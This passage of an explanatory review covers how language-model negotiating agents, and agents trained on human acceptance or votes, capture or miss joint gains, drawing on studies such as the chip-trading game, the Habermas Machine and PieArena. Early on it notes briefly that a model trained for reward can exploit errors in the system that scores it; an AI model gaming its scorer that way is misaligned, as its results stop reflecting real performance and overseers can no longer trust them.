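Listing every deal solves the problem for A and B. For larger negotiations, an agent can calculate its candidates instead of sampling them. *ASTRA* does this with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best combination under constraints, and its offers are Pareto-efficient by construction. The quality of the calculation depends on how accurate the figures are for what each side values.

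### When the agent pays for being unusual

Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from human behaviour. Without a penalty like this, a model trained for reward can drift into strange language or exploit errors in the system that scores it. The penalty also makes unusual deals less likely.

Suppose the agent chooses the deal with the highest value of

log(P_A × P_B) + t × log(how often people propose the deal)

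where t sets the strength of the penalty. If people propose the even split 100 times as often as the 80/80 trade, the split gets an advantage of t × log 100, or about 4.6t. On the logistic curve with a scale of 5, the trade's advantage in acceptance is log(0.999/0.776), or about 0.253. The trade wins only if t is below 0.253/4.6, which is about 0.055.

Saturation makes this worse. With a scale of 2, the trade's lead in acceptance is so small that it would win only if t were below 0.003. With thresholds spread evenly from 40 to 100, it would win for any t up to about 0.6. Whether a given penalty is harmless therefore depends on how choosy people are, which the developer may not know.

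The same formula describes a common way of training language models with reinforcement learning. The training rewards good outputs and subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal result of such training, in which each output's probability is proportional to

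original probability × e^(reward/β)

If the original model imitates people and the reward is the logarithm of the chance that both sides accept, the trained model's most probable deal is the one that scores highest under the previous formula with t = β. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the trade's probability relative to the split by about 13. But the trade started out 100 times less likely than the split, so the trained model still proposes the split about eight times as often as the trade.

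If the original model gives the trade a probability of zero, multiplying by any reward leaves it at zero, so the agent can't learn to propose the trade however small the penalty is.

Human bias is one reason trades are rare, but here too unbiased people could produce the same numbers. Suppose one pair in 100 has priorities like A and B's and always makes the trade, while the other 99 have priorities that make an even split their best deal. The split is then 99 times as common as the trade, even though nobody has made a mistake. If the agent measures human behaviour across all pairs, ignoring their priorities, A and B's trade again loses unless t is below about 0.055.

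## What have agents built around human acceptance done in experiments?

In a chip-trading game, groups of people captured about 59% of the possible gains from trade, while groups of agents whose offers were refused more often captured 80% (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*). The researchers did not train any agent to win acceptance, but their results show that a high acceptance rate can go with small gains. Others have trained agents on what people accept or vote for, but they mostly measured approval rather than how much value the agents missed.

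### The chip-trading game

Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player also has a private value for every other colour, which the computer draws at random between 10 cents and a dollar. On each turn, one player offers some chips of one colour for some chips of another, and the other two say yes or no without seeing each other's answer. If both say yes, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. Each player makes three offers, so a game has nine offers.

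The players gain when chips move to someone who values them more. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90, every blue chip that moves from the first to the second creates 70 cents of joint gain, however many green chips are given in return. Because the researchers set all the values, they could calculate the largest total gain that would leave nobody worse off than at the start, and how much of it each group had missed.

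The 216 participants, all from the United States, played in groups of three. Each group played two games, and each person received their gain from one game in cash. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have and rules out sets that don't fit their answers. It makes the offer with the highest expected gain, which is its own gain multiplied by the chance that somebody accepts. It accepts any trade that leaves it better off.

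| Share of the best possible joint gain | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The Bayesian agents' lead over people was statistically significant with three and four colours, but not with two. Both language models date from May 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

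People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered, which Qian and colleagues interpret as a fairness norm. But this can't be the main reason they gained less than Bayesian agents, because the agents traded at a similar rate. In completed three-colour trades, people gave an average of 1.04 chips for each chip they received, and Bayesian agents gave 0.94. Yet people gained an average of $1.21 when they made the offer, and Bayesian agents gained $3.17. Most of the difference must come from trading more chips at once or from choosing colours whose values differ more.

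People accepted each other's offers more often than the Bayesian agents accepted each other's, and the researchers never mixed the two groups. Since the Bayesian agents take any trade that helps them, a refusal meant that neither of the other two players would have gained or that they lacked the chips. The proposer lost a turn but learned something about the others' values. People might have refused some of the same offers out of annoyance, even when accepting would have helped them.

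In its accepted three-colour trades, GPT-4o, by contrast, gave an average of about 1.8 chips for each chip it received and gained only 44 cents. The other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted its offers, and the groups captured about as much joint gain as people did. Qian and colleagues call this approach acceptance-maximizing and found that it often led a model to commit its chips early and then lack them for a better trade.

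### What a reward for acceptance would favour

The Bayesian agents weigh both their own gain and the chance of acceptance. The table compares four opening offers for a hypothetical agent rewarded only for acceptance. This agent values blue chips at 20 cents, and the other two players accept any trade that leaves them better off. The last column allows for the chance that nobody accepts.

| Offer | Chance that someone accepts | Agent's gain if someone does | Expected joint gain |
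|---|---|---|---|
| 1 blue for 1 green | 80% | $0.30 | $0.44 |
| 10 blue for 10 green | 80% | $3.00 | $4.41 |
| 10 blue for 5 green | 97% | $0.50 | $4.13 |
| 10 blue for 2 green | 100% | −$1.00 | $3.50 |

The first two offers are equally likely to succeed, because another player accepts either one if they value blue at more than 50 cents. Each of the two other players has a five in nine chance of valuing it that highly, so the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − (4/9)², or about 80%. The larger trade creates ten times as much value, but a reward for acceptance gives the agent no reason to prefer it.

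The agent would maximize its reward by offering ten blue chips for two green ones. It would lose a dollar on the trade, and the joint gain would also be lower on average. At this price, even a player who values blue chips less than the agent does would accept, whereas at one green chip per blue chip, only players who value blue chips at more than 50 cents would buy.

This result is consistent with the earlier proof that the most acceptable deal is efficient, because the proof's conditions don't hold here. The other players accept any offer that gives them a gain, however small, and nobody checks whether the offer is good for the agent making it.

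Qian and colleagues also tried two smaller language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. About 90% of their offers swapped one chip for one chip, as in the first row, and their groups gained much less than people did. This doesn't show that rewarding acceptance caused such offers. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations may have made the larger models concede too readily, but they did not test this.

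### Earlier agents that predicted people's answers

Researchers built negotiating agents with learned models of human behaviour well before large language models. Sarit Kraus, Ya'akov Gal and colleagues tested several in Colored Trails, a game in which players on a board of coloured squares exchange resources to reach their goals. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reviews this work.

One of these agents, SIGAL, played a two-person game with a phase for revealing private information and a phase for bargaining. It combined machine learning, which predicts how a person will respond, with decision theory, which uses those predictions to choose the move with the highest expected payoff. SIGAL did significantly better than people in both roles. An agent that followed the game's equilibrium strategy, which assumes rational opponents, did not do significantly better than people in either role.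 PAL, another agent that combined the two methods, did better than people in both roles of a game in which players could break their agreements.

These results suggest that agents do better when they predict what real people will do than when they assume people are rational. They don't show that the agents found trades that people had missed, since an agent can also beat human players by taking a larger share from its partner. To tell which happened, one would need both sides' scores and the highest combined score they could have reached.

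Agents without a model of the other side can fail to learn even from a refusal. In *Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation* (2024), a GPT model traded apples, bananas and oranges with people. It was instructed to make only offers that benefited itself, and it sometimes repeated an offer the person had already rejected.

### Three systems trained on endorsement or votes

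Researchers at DeepMind have built three systems around predictions of what people will endorse or vote for. The first, by Bakker and colleagues, drafts statements of common ground and picks the one with the highest predicted agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed it into the second, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The third is an agent that Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained to divide money among the players of an investment game in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*.

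| Study | What the system maximizes | Participants | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | Average predicted agreement | 3,211, including those who supplied training data | Beat statements from models without this training more than 70% of the time |
| Koster and colleagues | Predicted votes | 2,508 in the main test | 54.5% to 66.2% of votes against three standard rules |
| Tessler and colleagues | Rank in a simulated election | 5,734 across all experiments | Preferred to human mediators' statements 56% of the time |

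The approval figures all show how the system did against some alternative, but not how close its output came to the best statement or rule the group could have had.

### Votes for a way to share money

Koster and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. In their game, four players receive coins each round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule determines how much each player gets back. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people contributed, and predicted votes from each player's payout relative to the coins that player started with. They then trained another network on these simulated players, and it learned a rule that would win their votes.

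The agent's rule favoured players who gave a large share of what they had, so a poor player who put in most of a small endowment did well. Players who put in less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. Human players played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, then voted for one. The agent's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal sharing, 60.8% against a rule that paid players in proportion to the coins they put in, and 54.5% against a rule that paid them in proportion to the share of their own coins they put in.

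The agent also did better than human referees. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players to divide the fund themselves and paid them £2 for each vote. Players preferred the agent's rule 63.3% of the time. An agent trained on predicted votes can therefore find a rule that people prefer to the ones other people apply, which an agent trained to imitate the referees probably would not have done. However, the voters had seen what each rule paid them, while A and B must judge a proposal before living with it.

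Imitations of people were useful as practice partners here, whereas agents learned bad habits from them in the earlier negotiation experiments. Koster and colleagues trained a second agent with simulated players that only maximized their own returns. Real players preferred the original agent's rule to the second agent's 57.2% of the time. The second agent's rule paid too little to the richest player, who soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less.

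This game has a known maximum. If the players start a round with E coins in all and contribute C of them, they end with

E − C + 1.6C = E + 0.6C

The joint gain is therefore 0.6 coins for every coin contributed, however the rule divides the fund. Four players who start with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins can gain at most 13.2 coins in a round, and if they contribute half their coins, they gain half of that. Koster and colleagues measured this total and found that their rule struck a good balance between a high total and an equal division. But they compared the rules with one another and did not report what share of the maximum each reached.

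In the analysis of the votes, players' own payouts relative to their starting coins predicted how they voted in all four comparisons with other rules. The group's total contributions, which determine the joint gain, did not significantly predict votes in any comparison once the analysis took payouts into account. A larger fund can still win votes by raising people's payouts, but there is no sign that people voted for a larger joint gain as such. An agent that maximizes votes will therefore pursue joint gain only as far as that helps it win votes.

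### Statements that people endorse

The Habermas Machine works with opinions instead of money. People in a group of about five each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the winning statements.

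To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator after some training, and was promised a generous bonus for every statement that the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

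Predicting people's preferences seems to matter. According to a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed strongly. Bakker and colleagues had also found that people agreed slightly more with statements chosen by predicted agreement than with single drafts from the same model.

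A simulated election could also find A and B's trade if the candidates were complete deals. Both would rank the 80/80 deal above the even split, and under the usual ranked-voting methods an option can't win if everyone prefers another one on the ballot. The system would have to predict both rankings correctly, but not how strongly each side felt, and somebody would have to put the trade on the ballot.

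Some evidence suggests that the first winning statement was often not the most popular one the machine could have written. After seeing the winner, participants wrote critiques, and the machine used them to draft new statements. In the three main groups of participants, people preferred the revised winner to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check that this wasn't just because people had put more work into the later statement, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements, and people ranked the statements that used critiques higher. About a third of people still preferred the original winner, so unlike the 80/80 deal for A and B, the revision was not an improvement for everyone.

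### What high approval can hide

Even a perfect win rate for an AI mediator doesn't show how many points both sides are still missing. Suppose a human mediator offers A and B the deal worth 55 to each, and an AI mediator offers the one worth 75 to each. Both sides would prefer the AI's proposal every time, but they would still miss 5 points each. If the AI instead offered the deal worth 55 to each and the human offered an even split, both sides would again prefer the AI's proposal every time, but they would miss 25 points each.

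Approval of a statement is even harder to interpret, because people can endorse a statement that settles very little. A and B would probably both agree that they should find a fair delivery date and reasonable payment terms, but neither would gain a point from it. When Bakker and colleagues' system left out some participants' opinions, those participants agreed with the result less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This shows that the statements reflected the group's opinions and didn't just have general appeal, but not that they combined those opinions in the best way.

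One of their own examples, which they picked at random, shows how a better option might go unnoticed. Three people discussed whether to lower speed limits:

- The first wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones in built-up areas.
- The second wanted lower limits in general.
- The third thought most limits were fine and approved of reductions near schools and parks.

The machine's statement was that the current limits were appropriate and that there should be stricter enforcement and more education. It did not include lower limits in built-up areas, which the first two people would presumably have welcomed and the third might well have accepted. Nobody asked the three about that option, so we don't know whether they missed a better agreement, but they could have missed one even if they rated the machine's statement highly.

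Bakker and colleagues report that on 40.8% of the questions that divided a group, at least one of the machine's statements got at least mild agreement from everyone in the group. This may be close to the best possible result if the other groups had no common ground to find, or far from it if most of them did, but there is no benchmark to show which is true.

A search for common ground may also find some kinds of missed value more easily than others. A mediator that looks only for views that A and B share could find the handover location, which adds 5 points for each, and miss the trade, which adds 25 but depends on their different priorities. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. In response to such concerns, Tessler and colleagues argue that a group statement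 can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement.

Understandably, these researchers didn't report joint value, since political opinions don't come with a table of points. People's views also change during the discussion. Among one set of groups in the Habermas Machine experiments, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not rise. If a discussion changes what people want, the statement that best fit their original opinions may no longer be the best by the end.

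Newer systems could make approval even weaker evidence. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators still need people to read, write and return as a discussion develops, and explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. If a representative also approves the outcome, its approval is a prediction of what the person would say. A representative that is wrong about what its user wants could endorse a poor compromise without anyone noticing.

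In a direct test, researchers would give people private point tables, train an agent on which complete deals they accept, and report both the acceptance rate and the joint value of the agent's proposals as a share of the maximum. Qian and colleagues measured that share but did not train an agent on people's answers. The DeepMind researchers did train on people's responses, but they did not report the share.

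## Do current language models overlook the same trades?

Some language models do little better than picking at random among the deals both sides would accept, while others find more of the available gains than trained business students do. Li and colleagues had pairs of agents negotiate over five issues. Both sides wanted the same thing on one issue, but 77% of the deals missed the best outcome on it. In *PieArena*, pairs of GPT-5 agents captured 96% of the possible gains in a job negotiation, compared with 87% for pairs of students. The strength of the model probably explains much of the difference, but the tasks and measures differ too.

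### A test with every possible deal listed

Li and colleagues used 40 computer-generated scenarios framed as job offers or supply contracts. Each agent had a private scoring table worth up to 100 points and a reservation value equal to 30% of its best possible result. On each turn, it sent a message, proposed a complete deal and accepted or declined the other side's last proposal. Two model families took turns in each role. The agents had to describe their priorities truthfully in half the negotiations and could mislead each other in the rest. This made four negotiations per scenario, or 160 in all.

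The agents agreed in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. Only one of the 154 deals (0.7%) was Pareto-efficient, and the average deal fell 20.5% short of the highest possible joint value. Lying was not the main cause, since truthful agents still fell 19.5% short, compared with 21.6% for agents with permission to mislead, a difference that could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues compared these results with a baseline, the average over every deal that both sides would accept.

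| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Compatible issue missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

A random acceptable deal is a fairly strong baseline. For A and B, the ten deals that give each side at least 40 points have an average joint value of 127, compared with 100 for splitting everything. The agents beat the baseline on joint value by about 3.7 percentage points, but Li and colleagues found no detectable difference on the other two measures.

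Both of those measures are strict. A and B's 75/75 deal counts as inefficient, just as the 50/50 deal does, although it loses only a sixth as much joint value. A deal counted as missing the compatible issue unless it included the one settlement, out of five, that both sides liked best, so the 76.6% includes near misses. But the same rule applied to the random deals, so strictness can't explain why the agents did no better than chance.

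An agent can get a compatible issue right without understanding its partner, just by proposing the option that scores best for itself. The deal ends up with a different option only if one side proposes something worse for itself and the other accepts it. The proposer may be treating that option as a concession, as a person with the fixed-pie bias would, or it may be filling in the minor parts of a package without checking its own payoff table.

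### What the agents thought the other side wanted

Li and colleagues then had a language model read the fixed transcripts from one negotiator's perspective and report what the other negotiator wanted. The model identified the other negotiator's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five issues. It recognised the compatible issue 36.9% of the time, and its estimates of the other negotiator's reservation value were off by an average of 22.9 points. It was almost as confident when it got the top priority wrong as when it got it right.

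The most revealing test changed only the reader's payoff table. For example, an outsider with a stake in similar deals might read the transcript of A and B's negotiation. In one version, the outsider's table gives 70 points to payment terms, as B's does, and in another it gives 70 points to delivery. B's words and offers are the same in both versions, so the outsider should identify the same issue as B's top priority.

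The model identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched the negotiator's, and 51.6% of the time when they were opposed. Li and colleagues attribute this 15-point difference to projection, the same habit that leads A to think B cares most about delivery. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior made no difference.

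Most of the 15 points seem to come from the matching table, which let the reader guess correctly by luck when it projected its own priorities. An outsider with its original table was right 53.8% of the time, only slightly more often than with the opposed table.

However, projecting priorities doesn't explain why the agents missed the compatible issue, because the reader recognised that issue about as often with the matching table (34.1% of the time) as with the opposed one (35.3%). The two errors may therefore have separate causes in language models, as they seem to in people.

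Understanding the partner well also did little to improve the joint outcome. Li and colleagues split the negotiations in half by how accurately the reader understood the partners. Deals lost 20.0% of the joint value in the more accurate half and 21.3% in the less accurate half. The difference was larger on the compatible issue, which the more accurate half got right 26.7% of the time and the less accurate half 18.8%. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) likewise reports that a poor understanding of the other side doesn't explain why language models bargain badly.

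One model answered all these questions, and another might project less. Its answers about a partner may also differ from whatever shaped the agents' offers. The most serious gap is that Li and colleagues don't name either of the model families that negotiated, so we can't tell whether they tested leading models or small, cheap ones, or how those models would rank today.

### Stronger models usually make better deals

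*PieArena* names the models it tests. In its main test of value creation, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate salary, bonus, start date, location, job assignment and benefits. Their interests conflict on some issues and align on others. The researchers had 23 pairs of business students negotiate at the end of a negotiation course, and then had each model negotiate against a copy of itself 20 times.

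Another version of the test added a harness, extra software that prompts the model to track what the other side seems to want and to plan each round. The table shows the average share of the possible gain that pairs captured when they reached a verified deal.

| Who negotiated | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Grok 4 | 94.3% | 94.1% |
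| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Business students | 87.4% | – |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| o4-mini (high) | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the harness, the top three models did significantly better than the students and the bottom four did significantly worse. With the harness, none of the 13 models tested did significantly worse than the students.

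*PieArena* counts only gains above what each side would get without a deal, so a given percentage is harder to reach than the same share of joint value. A and B's even split reaches 62.5% of the highest joint value, but it gives each side only 10 points more than its reservation value. Together they gain 20 of a possible 80 points, which is 25% on *PieArena*'s measure. If A and B lost 20.5% of their highest joint value, as Li and colleagues' agents did on average, they would score about 59%. The difference between GPT-5 and those unnamed agents is therefore probably larger than it appears from the headline figures.

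A model can win a good share for itself without finding good trades. In negotiations between different models over several issues, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest estimated skill without the harness, though its lead over several others could be chance. That ranking measured how much of the gain each model took. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 faced each other in the job negotiation, they left a fifth of the possible gain unclaimed.

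The researchers also had students negotiate directly with GPT-5. In a price negotiation, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain on average. In a second job negotiation, the students took 53.8%, but that lead could be due to chance, even though they had just been coached on this kind of task. These figures also show how the gain was divided, not how large it was.

*PieArena* probably makes language models in general look better than they are, because it started with 326 models and kept only those that could, among other things, complete the job negotiation with a valid deal. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer generations of models since, so the scores may understate what their best models can do now. The students in the study all came from a single business school.

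*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found a similar advantage for stronger models in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a buyer with private information about demand negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a seller. The quantity determines the total profit, which the payment divides between the buyer and the seller.

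The companies' flagship models captured 98.9% of the highest possible joint profit, before any cost of delay, and the weakest group captured 91.0%. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side, which the flagships never did. The flagships took slightly longer to agree, 3.25 rounds against 2.75. Liang and Xu suggest that the flagships were searching through proposals instead of settling for an early one. Under the study's discounting, delay cost between 21% and 34% of the highest possible profit across all the models.

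The agents in this study knew the formulas for both sides' payoffs. They had to calculate a good contract and deal with uncertain demand, but they didn't have to discover anything like A and B's shared preference for a location. The results are therefore better evidence that stronger models calculate and search well than that they notice what the other side wants.

Newer models still miss possible gains. In the 160 tasks of *From Chats to Markets*, GPT-5.4 reached the Pareto frontier, allowing a small margin for error, only 14.5% of the time. A Claude model did so 21.2% of the time, often with lopsided deals. These figures conflict less than they seem to with GPT-5's average of 96% in *PieArena*, because a model can capture most of the gain in every negotiation and still seldom reach the frontier.

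### Who wins and who closes the deal

Two large tournaments, at Yale and MIT, provide less evidence about missed trades than their size suggests. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 2026) relayed Yale's description of research on which of five leading models comes out ahead in bargaining. Its numbers match the tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, by a team mostly from Yale. That tournament compared DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, all released in 2025. Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products.

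They bargained only over price, with no second issue to trade against it, so the tournament can't show whether the models overlook integrative trades.

Being accommodating can backfire. The model that opened with demanding prices and then conceded gradually won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. As a buyer, the most accommodating model won the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

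MIT's competition included negotiations with room for trade. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited people around the world to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with each other over a chair sale, a rental and a job. MIT Sloan puts the final total at more than 180,000 negotiations, and an earlier analysis covered about 120,000.

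Ruthless agents did not do best, though many contestants had assumed they would. In the earlier analysis, agents with warmer instructions created more joint value in the rental and job negotiations because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no significant effect on joint value, and warm agents earned fewer points for themselves.

Agents can create more value on average without finding any trades, just by reaching agreement more often. Suppose A and B's even split has a joint value of 100, and failing to agree leaves both with nothing. If one type of agent reaches that split in 90% of negotiations and another in 70%, their average joint values are 90 and 70, but both types miss the trade every time.

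### Model, task or instructions?

The choice of model seems to matter most. In the same *PieArena* scenario, the models' averages ranged from 75% to 96%. In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic had Claude agents trade books on behalf of its employees, then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. Instructions and planning aids can still help a weaker model a great deal, as the harness did for Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

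Differences in the task probably explain some of the remaining gap between *PieArena* and Li and colleagues. The job negotiation included salary, so a pair could choose the location or start date that created the most value and adjust the salary to compensate whoever lost out. Li and colleagues' agents had five possible settlements per issue and no flexible payment to trade against them. Similar job negotiations are also common teaching exercises and may appear in the models' training data, whereas Li and colleagues generated new scenarios.

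Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running GPT-5 and a weaker named model through Li and colleagues' 40 scenarios. If GPT-5 found the compatible issue in nearly every deal, the unnamed models were probably just weak. If it did little better than chance, the success reported in *PieArena* would depend more on the task than it now appears to.

### Did the models learn this from people?

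Language models learn from human writing, so they could have picked up the fixed-pie bias from it. Li and colleagues describe the missed compatible issue as a sign of this bias.

But agents that ignored the compatible issue would also miss the shared optimum about 77% of the time, so a miss rate this close to chance doesn't show that the agents mistakenly believed they disagreed about the issue. If both agents believed that and always split the issue down the middle, they would miss the optimum every time. People seem to do considerably better than chance in Thompson's simulation, where 61% of pairs got both compatible issues right, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

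Language models also don't negotiate exactly like people by default. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared the two in a strategy game that depends on alliances. Training on human negotiations brought the models' tactics closer to those of human players, although differences remained, for example in how much they reassured others. The study didn't measure missed trades, but it suggests that training on large amounts of human text isn't enough to make a model negotiate like a person.

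There are at least three other possible causes. One is that the prompt, rather than human examples, leads an agent to project its own priorities onto the other side. The agent's own payoff table is often the only list of priorities it can see, so it may use those numbers to guess the other side's.

Another possible explanation is trained agreeableness. After learning to predict text, most models go through *post-training*, which teaches them to follow instructions and give answers that people like. The Yale researchers argue that training for fluency and agreeableness conflicts with what a negotiator needs. An agent that accepts the first tolerable package could easily miss a better one. Agreeableness less naturally explains the results on the compatible issue, because an agent that gave its partner whatever it wanted would reach the outcome both sides prefer.

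Training agents for results can make them less accommodating. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), reinforcement learning taught small models to hold on to what they valued and concede on issues that mattered little to them. The share of games in which they conceded too much fell from 17.3% to 13.6%, while the share in which they strongly protected their own value rose from 17.3% to 24.2%. This shows that training can change the habit of conceding too much, but it doesn't show where the habit came from.

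A fourth possibility is weak search, where an agent understands the other side well enough but compares too few packages. *PieArena* supports this explanation, since its harness raised many scores by prompting models to track preferences and plan ahead, without changing the models. But the harness did both at once, so the overall gain doesn't separate the effect of better search from that of better understanding the partner.

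Reasoning before answering might help with either problem. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were less susceptible to anchoring in price negotiations. Yet o4-mini, also a reasoning model, was among the weakest in *PieArena*, so such reasoning is evidently not enough to find good trades.

The most useful comparison would be between a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, and the same model after post-training. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 such pairs predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiations and repeated games of cooperation or coordination. They measured the probability each model gave to the possible decisions, such as accepting or rejecting an offer.

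The base model predicted people better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons, but post-trained models did better on one-off games and on the first round of longer ones. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards what people approve of and away from how people behave once they start reacting to each other.

If this carries over to beliefs about the other side, base models should show more of any bias that comes from human text. But a model can predict what people do without negotiating like them. It could predict perfectly that A will propose an even split and still propose the trade when it negotiates. The games also contained no trades across issues.

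Researchers could adapt the method to test the causes directly. They could show both versions of a model the same transcript of A and B's negotiation, tell each that it is A, and measure the probability it gives to B wanting A's preferred location. Repeating this without A's payoff table would show how much the payoff table affects the answer. The table below lists the results expected from each cause and a further test for each.

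| Possible cause | Expected result | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Bias learned from human text | The base model already expects conflict over the location | Ask what B wants before the conversation starts |
| Projection from the prompt | Both versions guess B's priorities better without A's table | Give the model a different table |
| Trained agreeableness | Both versions read B equally well, but the post-trained one accepts worse deals | Reward the model for holding out for better terms |
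| Weak search | Both versions read B well but propose poor packages | Ask for the best deal with both tables in view |

A poor result from a base model wouldn't prove that it had copied people, because it might just be bad at the task. Training two identical models, one on informed negotiators and another on uninformed ones, would be a stricter test, but it would be expensive for a large model.

The evidence that models inherit the fixed-pie bias from human writing is weak so far. The models in *PieArena* presumably all learned from overlapping bodies of text, yet some left a quarter of the possible gain unclaimed and others almost none. Human writing also includes textbooks that explain how to find integrative trades. Even if models absorb the bias, it doesn't seem to stop the stronger ones from finding most of the available value.

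## Is knowing both sides' priorities enough to make the trade?

A and B might still miss their trade even if each knew the other's priorities. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Salesforce researchers gave each of two language-model agents a list of the other's priorities. The agents' deals moved closer to efficient ones, but about two-thirds of the original shortfall remained, which suggests that misreading the other side was not the only cause.

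### Telling agents what the other side wants

A buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. The computer randomly set how much each term mattered to each agent. An informed agent also saw the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model with downloadable weights. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions. An agent's score runs from 0 for the worst contract it could sign to 1 for the best.

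| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing both agents of each other's priorities raised the total by less than 5%. When only the seller was informed, the buyer gained 0.069, which is unlikely to be chance, and the seller lost 0.044, which could be. In a repeat of the experiment with another 2025 model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016. It is therefore safer to conclude that the seller didn't benefit from knowing what the buyer wanted than that the knowledge hurt the seller.

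The distance from each deal to the nearest Pareto-efficient one is a better measure of missed trades than the total. The researchers report this distance for a second experiment, where informing both agents cut the average from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen3 and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek-R1. If A and B's points are divided by 100 to match this scale, their even split is about 0.40 from the nearest efficient deal. So even the uninformed agents came much closer to an efficient deal than A and B do.

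These distances cover only pairs that reached a deal. In the second experiment, 5% of the uninformed Qwen3 pairs and 13% of the informed pairs failed to agree. If failures count as zero, the average total fell slightly, from 1.05 to 1.01, when both agents had the information. But uninformed pairs had failed 13% of the time in the first experiment under the same conditions, so the difference in failure rates may be due to chance.

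### Concessions without a return

The agents took in at least some of the information in the lists. The researchers had a language model read the agents' written reasoning and extract their beliefs about each other. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers' beliefs about the seller's priorities were more than 70% accurate. Before anyone had made an offer, one buyer correctly noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and an annual service plan.

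The final price still followed the first price named much more closely than it followed how much either agent cared about price. If the agents had traded across terms, a buyer who cared little about price would have paid more to get the model or interior it wanted. Such trades should have been common, because price made up only 17% of what buyers cared about. But when sellers gave way on the model or interior, the average price was within $1,000 of what it was when buyers gave way.

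To check whether agents got anything back for their concessions, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. They calculated two scores:

concession = Σ max(0, d_f × Δ_f)

own gain = (1/K) × Σ sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

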